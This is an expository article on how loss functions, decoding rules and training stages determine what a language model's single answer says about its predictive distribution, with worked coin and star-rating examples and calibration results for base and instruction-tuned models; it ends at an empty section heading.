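# What a language model's single answer says about its predictive distribution

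## Loss functions, the summaries they reward, and how a language model is trained

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A question therefore has a very large number of possible answers, each with its own probability, and together these probabilities form the model's predictive distribution. The person who asked usually sees one answer, which might be a random draw from the distribution, the most likely answer, something closer to an average, or the kind of answer that was rewarded during training. Most of the useful theory comes from statisticians, who met the same problem much earlier when weather forecasters and economists had to publish a single number.

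### One coin, three distributions

Given a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model may continue a story in which somebody tosses it, predict the next toss, or state how likely heads is. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a similar coin to distinguish three things that a model's output probabilities could represent, which they call the completion, response and event distributions.

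The completion distribution describes how often each continuation follows in the kind of text the model learned from. Heads would get exactly 70% here only if people wrote about coins after watching them land and always reported what they saw, and people do not write that way. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which language models lean towards calling green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) for the finding that models favour heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin, because heads is the more common word in the training text.

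The event distribution is the coin's own 70/30. Wagner and Abend think that asking a model to write out the probability is the only common way of using it that aims for this distribution. The number it writes can still be wrong. When *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on data about coins, the models learned too strong a bias, and every one of them gave a probability above 0.9 for a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads.

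When a model is asked for a prediction, its response distribution describes what it will answer, which can differ from how likely each outcome is. Someone who knows that a coin favors heads, and wants to be right as often as possible, predicts heads every time. A model that does this perfectly gives "heads" a probability of 100%, which is not an estimate of how often the coin lands heads. The same difference arises with ordinary text. If the prompt is just "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should resemble how often it follows those words in real text. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy compared these two kinds of prompts in 2023 and treated the gap between the results as a shortcoming of the models. Wagner and Abend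 reply that such a gap should be expected.

This affects how people should interpret experiments. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips of coins whose true chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%. It asked them to predict the next flip after each partial history, and treated the probability they gave "heads" as their estimate of the coin's bias. It compared this with the standard Bayesian estimate for someone who starts with no opinion, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which is 74.5% after 75 heads in 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100%. *BayesBench* counts the larger models' behaviour as overconfidence, but it could also mean that they were doing the requested task better, because the prompt asked for a prediction and a good predictor facing a 75% coin should put nearly all its probability on heads. Asking the models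 to state the coin's bias in words would help distinguish these explanations.

Wagner and Abend's paper is, as they acknowledge, a conceptual analysis with many simplifications. Its account of prediction also assumes that only an exactly right answer counts. If near misses get partial credit, or if some mistakes are worse than others, the best response changes.

### What each loss rewards

The following terms come from *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010). A functional is a rule that turns a distribution into a value, such as its mean or median. A scoring function, or loss, S(x, y) is the penalty for answering x when the outcome is y. A Bayes act is an answer with the lowest expected penalty under a given distribution. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if the functional's value is a Bayes act under every distribution.

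Heads and tails have no middle value, so a question with a numerical answer is a better test. How many tosses will the 70% coin take to land tails for the first time, including that toss? The answer is 1 with probability 0.3, 2 with probability 0.21, 3 with probability 0.147, and so on, with each probability 0.7 times the one before. Someone who knows this distribution still has to choose one number as an answer.

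Under squared error, the penalty is (x − y)². If the distribution has mean μ, the expected penalty is (x − μ)² plus the variance. The answer doesn't affect the variance, so the best choice is x = μ. For the coin, that is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33 tosses.

Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome. Raising the answer slightly increases the penalty by that amount for every outcome at or below the answer and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. Raising the answer therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, which stops being true at the median. The probability of tails on the first toss is 0.3 and the probability of tails within two tosses is 0.51, so the median is 2.

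The tilted loss, also called quantile loss, is α per unit when the answer is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x, raising the answer slightly from x adds (1 − α) × F(x) per unit to the expected loss and removes α × (1 − F(x)), a net change of F(x) − α. The expected loss is lowest where F(x) reaches α, which is the definition of the α-quantile. With α = 0.9, each unit too low adds nine times as much loss as each unit too high. The best answer is then 7, because tails shows up within six tosses 88% of the time and within seven 92%.

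Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The expected loss is one minus the probability of the answer given, so the best answer is the mode, which here is 1.

| Loss | Penalty for answer x when the outcome is y | Summary it rewards | Best answer for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | Mean | 3.33 |
| Absolute error | Distance between x and y | Median | 2 |
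| Tilted loss, α = 0.9 | 0.9 per unit too low, 0.1 per unit too high | 90% quantile | 7 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if x = y, otherwise 1 | Mode | 1 |
| Percentage error | Distance divided by y | Median after weighting each probability by 1/y | 1 |
| Relative error | Distance divided by x | Median after weighting each probability by y | 5 |

All of these answers come from the same knowledge of the coin. Anyone who saw only "7" or only "1", without knowing the loss, would misjudge what the forecaster expected.

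The number of losses that reward a given summary differs from row to row. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, a loss rewards the mean if and only if it has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) for some convex function φ. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Every loss in this family rewards the mean because the expected loss at any answer x exceeds the expected loss at the mean μ by φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x), which is never negative when φ is convex. Quantiles also have a large family of losses, obtained by applying the tilted loss after transforming the scale with any increasing function. For the mode, Gneiting (2017) showed in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that with a finite set of answers, zero-one loss is the only loss that always makes the most probable answer best, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every penalty.

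When some errors are penalized more than others, the best prediction may not be the likeliest outcome. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the loss is 1.6 for wrongly predicting heads but 0.4 for wrongly predicting tails, then predicting heads has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 and predicting tails has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Tails is therefore the better prediction. The response distribution in Wagner and Abend's sense puts all its probability on the Bayes act, the answer with the lowest expected loss, which is guaranteed to be the likeliest answer only when all errors have the same loss.

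A well-informed forecaster can score worse than an ignorant one when nobody specifies the loss. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Under squared error the statistician did best, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and under relative error the optimist beat her, 0.87 to 0.97. She lost in both cases because the mean was not the Bayes act for either loss. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the Bayes act for each loss had penalties of 0.86 and 0.75, lower than anyone else's.

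Gneiting advises telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking them for a particular functional. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complain that surveys ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Most questions that people type into a language model likewise specify neither a loss nor a functional.

### Why no loss rewards the mode of a continuous quantity

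Zero-one loss works for the coin because every possible answer has a nonzero probability. It doesn't work for tomorrow's exact temperature, because any single value, carried to infinitely many decimals, has probability zero. Every answer then has an expected penalty of 1, so no answer is better than another. The obvious fix is to remove the penalty when the answer falls within a distance c of the outcome. The best answer is then the midpoint of whichever interval of width 2c holds the most probability, and as c shrinks, that midpoint moves to the peak of the density curve. Statisticians call a functional elicitable if some loss has it, and nothing else, as the best answer. In 2010 Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether the mode of a continuous quantity was elicitable.

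Heinrich (2014) proved that the mode is not elicitable in *The mode functional is not elicitable*. His proof uses density curves with a very tall, very thin spike. The top of the spike is the mode, but the spike can hold so little probability that no number of observations guarantees even one near it. Real quantities seldom have such distributions, which left some doubt about whether the result matters in practice. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) removed most of that doubt in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, which shows that the result holds even for continuous curves with a single peak.

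Suppose some loss did reward the mode, and take two nearly flat curves between 0 and 1, one with a barely visible peak at 0.2 and the other with a barely visible peak at 0.8. The loss has to make 0.2 the better answer on the first curve and 0.8 the better answer on the second. As the peaks flatten and vanish, both curves approach the same uniform distribution. Each answer's expected loss therefore approaches the same value along either curve, so the two answers must tie. Such ties arise on every interval, for any pair of answers inside it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler use them to show that the loss cannot depend on the answer, except in cases of probability zero, and so cannot reward the mode.

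The variance is not elicitable either, but it can be computed from the mean and the average square, each elicited with its own loss. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, found that the mode cannot be obtained this way from any finite number of well-behaved intermediate quantities. They also tested the margin method on a mixture of two bell curves, with 10,000 observations in each of 1,000 trials. With a margin of 0.1, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the rival peak in only 447 trials. This was a hard case, since the true peak is only about 3% higher than its rival, but it shows that a small margin does not guarantee an estimate near the true mode.

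Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to text, because a finite list of answers always has a most probable member and zero-one loss rewards choosing it. But when the answer is a number on a fine scale, such as a price or a dose, a developer who wants the single most likely value has no exact loss to train with.

### Cross-entropy and the stages of training

The losses so far evaluate a single answer, but other scores evaluate a full set of stated probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a score proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the distribution she actually believes, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

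The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the coin, stating a probability p for heads has an expected penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest where 0.7 / p = 0.3 / (1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the expected penalty is 0.61 for stating 70%, 0.69 for stating 50% and 1.39 for stating 99%. Stating 100%, which was the ideal for a model whose only task was to predict the toss, has an infinite expected penalty because the coin has a 30% chance of landing tails.

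The same holds for any number of outcomes. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the standard decomposition of the expected logarithmic penalty into the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the stated one. The forecaster cannot change the entropy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Waghmare and Ziegel also prove that this carries over to conditional distributions, which is the case that applies to a language model because it must produce a separate distribution for every preceding text.

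Accuracy scores a stated distribution by whether its most likely answer was correct. By a theorem in Gneiting's paper, this score is also proper, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who says 51% heads and one who says 99% heads get the same score on every toss. High accuracy therefore reveals which answer a model ranks first, but very little about the rest of its distribution.

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses the logarithmic score. The model assigns probabilities to the next token across a huge body of text, and training reduces the average logarithmic penalty, called cross-entropy loss in machine learning. This produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training continues on example responses to instructions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that both stages minimise the KL divergence from the data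 distribution to the model's distribution, plus a constant. The data differ between the stages, however, and so does the distribution the model learns to match. If the example responses come from people or programs that always answer "heads" when asked to predict the coin, a model that copies the examples perfectly will say heads 100% of the time, because it has learned the distribution of their decisions rather than that of the coin's outcomes.

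Many models then go through preference optimisation, in which people, or other models standing in for them, judge which of several responses is better, and training raises the probability of the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate reward model fitted to the judgements, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program or an answer key that can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The size of this penalty matters a great deal. Without it, training again favours the Bayes act, with a reward in place of a loss, because the reward is highest, as Wagner and Abend note, for a model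 that puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

So the ideal solution under cross-entropy is a whole distribution, while under an unrestrained reward it is a single best response. Real models only approach these ideals, and their error can be small on average but large in some cases. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that even a model with nearly perfect cross-entropy may, in the worst case, generate long texts whose unpredictability drifts far from that of real text. A one-word answer about a coin leaves much less room for such drift than a ten-page story.

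### Drawing an answer or choosing the likeliest

A trained model produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding method uses them to generate text. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In sampling, a setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values give likelier tokens a larger share. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, a 70/30 split between two tokens becomes roughly 84/16.

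An answer sampled at temperature 1 is a random draw from the model's predictive distribution. Unlike the mean, a draw is not a functional of the distribution, because two draws from the same distribution can differ. Many draws together approximate the distribution, but a single draw reveals little more than that the model gave this answer some probability, more likely a large one than a small one.

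Psychologists call the two policies matching and maximising. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial review, presents them as alternative ways to act on the same probabilities. They differ in accuracy, as Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) show for a 70/30 choice in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*. Somebody who always picks the likelier option is right 70% of the time. Somebody who picks it 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general, picking the likelier option with probability q gives an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1.

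A model that has learned the coin's bias perfectly and answers by sampling will therefore predict the toss correctly 58% of the time, 12 percentage points less than if it always chose the likelier side. This is a defect in a quiz, where accuracy matters. But sampling is needed to simulate a thousand tosses or write a thousand different stories, because always choosing the likeliest option would produce the same result every time.

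People do not reliably maximise. In one of Saldana and colleagues' experiments, adults made 240 choices between geometric shapes and earned money for correct ones. With two shapes, one of which paid off 70% of the time, their choices tended to fall between matching and maximising. With three shapes, they moved closer to maximising. Guinea baboons tended to maximise in both versions of the task. Saldana and colleagues suspect that people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and that they stop looking when it becomes too much work. Recorded human guesses are therefore not pure Bayes acts, and a model trained on human text that imitates them well should reproduce some of their scatter.

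Sampling also cannot restore variety that the distribution has lost. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) tested Llama-3 with instructions to flip a coin, some of which specified a fair coin. The model answered heads in all 660 flips, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Most of these answers were sampled at random, but from a distribution that gave tails almost no probability.

### Strings, meanings and events

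"The most probable answer" is still ambiguous, because a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens and people care about what the strings mean. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which are three strings with the same meaning. To get a distribution over meanings, Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing, which we can call a semantic class. Nobody can list every string, so in practice they sample many responses at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each one to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears.

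The most probable string can differ in meaning from the most probable answer, because several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.40, "Paris" 0.35 and "It's Paris" 0.25. "Rome" is the most probable string, but Paris is the most probable answer, with a total of 0.60. This is a known weakness of the mode in general. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the mode, unlike the mean, can shift when one sums over part of the description. Zero-one loss therefore has two versions for text. The model's best answer is "Rome" if only one exact string counts as correct, and "Paris" if any wording does. Greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find either the most probable string or the most probable meaning, since the most probable first token can lead into many continuations that are each improbable.

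Adding up the probabilities of "Heads", "It's heads" and "The coin landed on heads" gives the probability that the model will say heads in some form. Whether this equals the coin's chance of landing heads is an empirical question. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Among all the questions on which its leading answer has a probability of 70%, for example, that answer should be right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models come remarkably close to this on many factual questions, although nobody trained them to do so.

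## Base models answering factual and mathematical questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models are calibrated by asking a model the same question many times and comparing how often its answers matched each other to how often they were right. This is a good case to start with because each question has one correct answer and a base model was trained only to predict text, so no reward has pushed its answers in a particular direction.

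### Fifty answers to each question

The questions came from four datasets, none of them multiple choice. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly competition-level math, TriviaQA trivia, and SimpleQA factual questions chosen because OpenAI's older models did poorly on them. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, followed by the real question, and the model generated 50 responses at temperature 1. For most of the math questions, a script extracted the final answer. For the factual questions, another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as the same answer.

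The model's confidence is the share of the 50 responses that fall in the largest semantic class. If 35 of them say Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if Paris is the reference answer. The experiment tests whether the model's confidence matches its probability of being right.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these evaluations, on up to 10,000 questions each. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many came in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

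### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Pretraining has no explicit confidence target, so it isn't obvious why agreement among a model's samples would match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues start from a model in which the two differ. Suppose that whenever 70% of its samples agree, the leading answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment can improve this model without teaching it any new facts. On those questions, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the leading class by 9/14 (about 0.64), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The leading class drops from 0.70 to 0.60, and all other answers together rise from 0.30 to 0.40.

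In the 60% of cases where the leading answer is right, the correct text has six sevenths of its former probability, and the logarithmic penalty rises by 0.154. In the other 40%, the correct text is a third more probable than before, and the penalty falls by 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288, a reduction of about 0.023. Pretraining is designed to reduce this penalty, so it should already have made this change.

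Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version. A model is locally loss-optimal if its cross-entropy loss can't be reduced by any rule that raises or lowers the probability of the leading class by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in its leading answers if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping the answers.

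The reason takes one line of calculus. Take the questions on which the model has confidence v, and let a be the fraction it gets right. Multiplying the leading class by eᵗ and rescaling changes the average loss by

log(1 − v + v eᵗ) − a t.

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is v − a. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no step of any size lowers the loss.

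A further theorem shows that being close to calibrated goes with being close to locally optimal. Small errors add little to the loss, though. At 70% confidence, a calibration gap of ten percentage points adds 0.023 to the loss, while a gap of one point adds about 0.0002. Training should therefore remove large errors and leave some small ones.

The theorem is true of bad models as well as good ones, so it can't establish that real language models are calibrated. To argue that they are, Nakkiran and colleagues need to assume that, after training, no adjustment that is easy for a base model to learn would lower its loss much. As partial support, they cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. It shows, roughly, that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments can improve a network that has the lowest loss among slightly larger networks. That actual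 training runs produce models this close to optimal is a plausible conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues also have to assume that a model trained on a vast mixture of text behaves as though it had trained on each test dataset.

### What a model has to predict before it starts writing

The adjustment is also difficult to make because it applies to whole answers, while a language model can only change the probability of its next token. Suppose a response about the capital of France starts with "Paris" with probability 0.40, "Rome" with probability 0.20 and "It's" with probability 0.40, and that "It's" leads to Paris three times out of four. Paris then has a total probability of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. To reduce this to 0.60, the model should multiply the probability of starting with "Paris" by 0.64 and leave the probability of "Rome" unchanged before rescaling. Because only three quarters of the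 responses starting with "It's" lead to Paris, the multiplier for "It's" is 1 − 0.36 × 0.75, or about 0.73. After rescaling, the three openings have probabilities of 0.34, 0.27 and 0.39.

The 0.75 in that calculation is the probability that a response starting with "It's" will say Paris. To make the adjustment, a model needs this number before it has written the rest of the response. It also needs the overall 0.70, because the size of the adjustment depends on it. A second theorem shows that, given such forecasts at each point in the response, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. Like the result of Błasiok and colleagues, this proves that a simple adjustment exists, but not that training finds it.

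So we should expect a base model to be calibrated on a set of questions if it can forecast, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. This forecast is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but may be impossible for a six-step word problem without working through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original model fixed. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, then trained the added weights to give those answers immediately. On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's distribution of answers and the trained model's forecast of it. Across 15 comparisons, covering five sizes and three response styles, calibration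 error was low when the forecast was good and high when it was poor.

Fifteen data points from one model family on one dataset are limited evidence, and most of the poor forecasts were for chain-of-thought, which differs from direct answering in other ways too. The most persuasive data point may be the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answering in full sentences, because it was hard to forecast and badly calibrated even though it did no reasoning.

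### Direct answers from base models

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets. Answering in a word or in a sentence made little difference. This fits the theory, since the adjustment acts on the meaning of an answer, not its phrasing.

Models with under a billion parameters were also about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers to hard questions vary enough, for example with 20% agreement where it is right 20% of the time. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger models were better calibrated, but they used the probability of the answer's letter rather than agreement between answers, so the results don't directly conflict.

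### After training on preferences or rewards

The theory applies to models trained with cross-entropy, including by supervised fine-tuning, at least on questions like those in the training data. It doesn't cover models trained on preferences or rewards, which may or may not be calibrated. In the experiments, many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Their samples agreed with each other more often than they were correct.

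"Instruction-tuned" covers several kinds of training, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two models derived from it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. This is expected under the theory, because only the DPO model had gone through a training stage without cross-entropy loss. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the DPO stage also introduced new data. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes the overconfidence to preference training's tendency to concentrate probability on the preferred answer.

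The best-known earlier example is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training (everything that follows pretraining) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each version, the report plots how often an answer letter (A to D) was correct against the probability the model gave it. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, while the post-trained model's points lie well away from it. OpenAI also found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training changed the probabilities a good deal but had little effect on how often the top answer was right.

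More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the calibration of six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, again from the probabilities of the answer letters. They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They also ran each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to test whether the template caused some of the miscalibration.

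| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration error went up in all six pairs. On average, instruction tuning raised it by 13 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 4. The chat template added almost 3 more points of calibration error and about 1 point of accuracy. In each family, the increase in calibration error was smaller for the larger model. This may be partly because, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. The comparison doesn't separate the effects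 of SFT and preference training, because the instruction-tuned models had been through several training stages. The Mistral comparison is more informative on that question, though it is small.

*SupportCal* (2026) uses this difference to adjust a tuned model's confidence towards that of its own base version, which it treats as the better-calibrated reference. The method doesn't need to be given correct answers, but it doesn't seem to work everywhere. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for models trained to reason at length. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematical benchmarks in every model it evaluated, before applying any reinforcement learning of its own. The claim that base models are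 calibrated is therefore too broad. The evidence for it is strong for models that have no post-training and answer directly, when confidence is taken from the letter probabilities or from agreement among samples.

Whether a reward damages calibration depends on what it encourages. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes one designed to make a model's samples agree more when its answer is more likely to be correct.

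### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought reasoning made even base models miscalibrated on mathematics. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself wasn't the cause. Perhaps surprisingly, they were underconfident when they used chain-of-thought.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how the samples spread out. Suppose a model writes 50 separate solutions to a word problem whose answer is 42. Thirty arrive at 42, and the other 20 contain slips and end in a dozen different wrong numbers, none of which appears more than a few times. The leading answer, 42, is right even though only 60% of the solutions reach it. If most problems look like this one, the leading answer is right nearly 100% of the time, while the agreement is only about 60%.

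Cross-entropy training would reward the model for putting more probability on 42, but this adjustment, which would repair its calibration, is hard to learn. From the first token, the model would have to give more probability to solutions that will end in 42, and it can't predict which ones will before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues note that chain-of-thought helps for the same reason, since it lets the model reach an answer that it could not have produced immediately.

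When instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering, they were underconfident on the easier GSM8K problems and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Zollo and colleagues studied nine newer models that reason before answering. For each question they took one response and checked how many of 100 further samples agreed with its answer. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions, so agreement among chains of reasoning can track accuracy closely. Post-training may raise confidence while reasoning lowers it, and the two errors may roughly cancel on some mathematics, but neither paper tests this. On the factual questions, further reasoning is less likely to expose a mistake that the model has absorbed from its training data, and Zollo and colleagues warn that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

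If a model reasons before answering, it also matters when we measure its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before thinking, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after thinking, which concerns whether this particular answer is correct. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that training can affect the two very differently. Li, Du and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one by SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

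Li and colleagues first tested whether a model's confidence before any reasoning, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities were, predicted which problems it would solve. Their score was the probability that a solved problem had higher confidence than an unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model scored 0.59, the SFT version 0.53 and the reinforcement-learning version 0.32. The reinforcement-learning version therefore tended to be more confident at the start on problems it went on to fail.

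After the reasoning, the order changed. When Li and colleagues took a vote among only the most confident tenth of the completed solutions, the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the SFT version's fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. These results concern ranking, not calibration. A model could rank its answers perfectly and still be 20 points too confident in all of them. The initial measure is also indirect, because the first token of a worked solution is seldom part of the answer. Still, the results suggest that the confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning may provide little useful information about its chances of being right until it has finished reasoning.

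### Averages and individual answers

Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated, and 70% of its samples agree on the answer to each of 100 questions. About 70 of those answers are right and 30 are wrong, but the level of agreement doesn't show which. The questions might also be a mixture of 50 about geography, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 50 about medieval law, where it is right 50% of the time. The model still counts as calibrated on the whole set because its average accuracy is 70%. Someone who relied on that figure for medieval law alone would overestimate the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

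The result also covers only the most common answer. If 70% of the samples are Paris and 20% are Rome, the result does not guarantee that Rome is right 20% of the time on such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect models to be calibrated across all the answers, because they think the corresponding set of adjustments is too large for a model to learn.

A person who asks once sees only one of the 50 responses, and it may not be the leading answer. Even if there were only two candidate answers and the model were calibrated on both, a randomly drawn response would be right 58% of the time, as in the coin example, compared with 70% for the leading answer. To learn the 70% figure, the person would have to ask many more times and group the answers by meaning.

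Finally, calibration depends on the questions. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a base model to be calibrated on them, because they were chosen so that the popular answer is right less often than in ordinary text. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, and OpenAI saw large improvements after the same post-training that had damaged its calibration on MMLU.

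## Ratings and translations: how the decoding rule selects a summary

Two systems with the same calibrated distribution can give different answers if they use different rules to choose an answer. Suppose a model reads a product review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. The review may be sarcastic, so the model gives one to five stars probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. The mode is 1. The median is 4, because one to three stars have a total probability of only 0.45, while one to four have 0.75. The mean is 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.05.

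If the probabilities are accurate, each answer can expect these results:

| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 1 | 35% | 2.05 | 6.95 |
| Median, 4 | 30% | 1.45 | 3.65 |
| Mean, 3.05 | 0% | 1.55 | 2.75 |
| Random draw | 28% | 1.81 | 5.50 |

Each summary does best on the loss it minimizes. A random draw doesn't do best on any of the losses, but it beats the mode on both measures of distance. Greedy decoding gives the mode when each rating is a single token, so a person who used it would see "1" and probably conclude that the model predicted an unhappy customer, even though it put 55% of the probability on four or five stars.

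### Averaging a model's answers

Researchers often use greedy decoding even when they plan to measure the error in stars or points. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the summary to suit the error measure. Their method, RAIL, samples several answers and takes the mean if the measure is squared error, or the median if it is absolute error. They tested it on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2. The models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, scored by root mean squared error, and predicted the stars in Amazon reviews, scored by average absolute error. Each test had 1,500 examples, with 16 sampled answers per example. Before taking the mean or median, the researchers sharpened the distribution to the equivalent of a temperature of 0.25.

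| PaLM-2 size | Similarity error, greedy | Similarity error, mean | Review error, greedy | Review error, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| S | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| L | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The matching summary did best every time, though only by 1% to 5%, and the largest model gained least on both tasks. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes have more concentrated distributions. If nearly all the probability is on one rating, the mean, median and mode are almost the same, so choosing between them makes little difference.

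### Training for the mean

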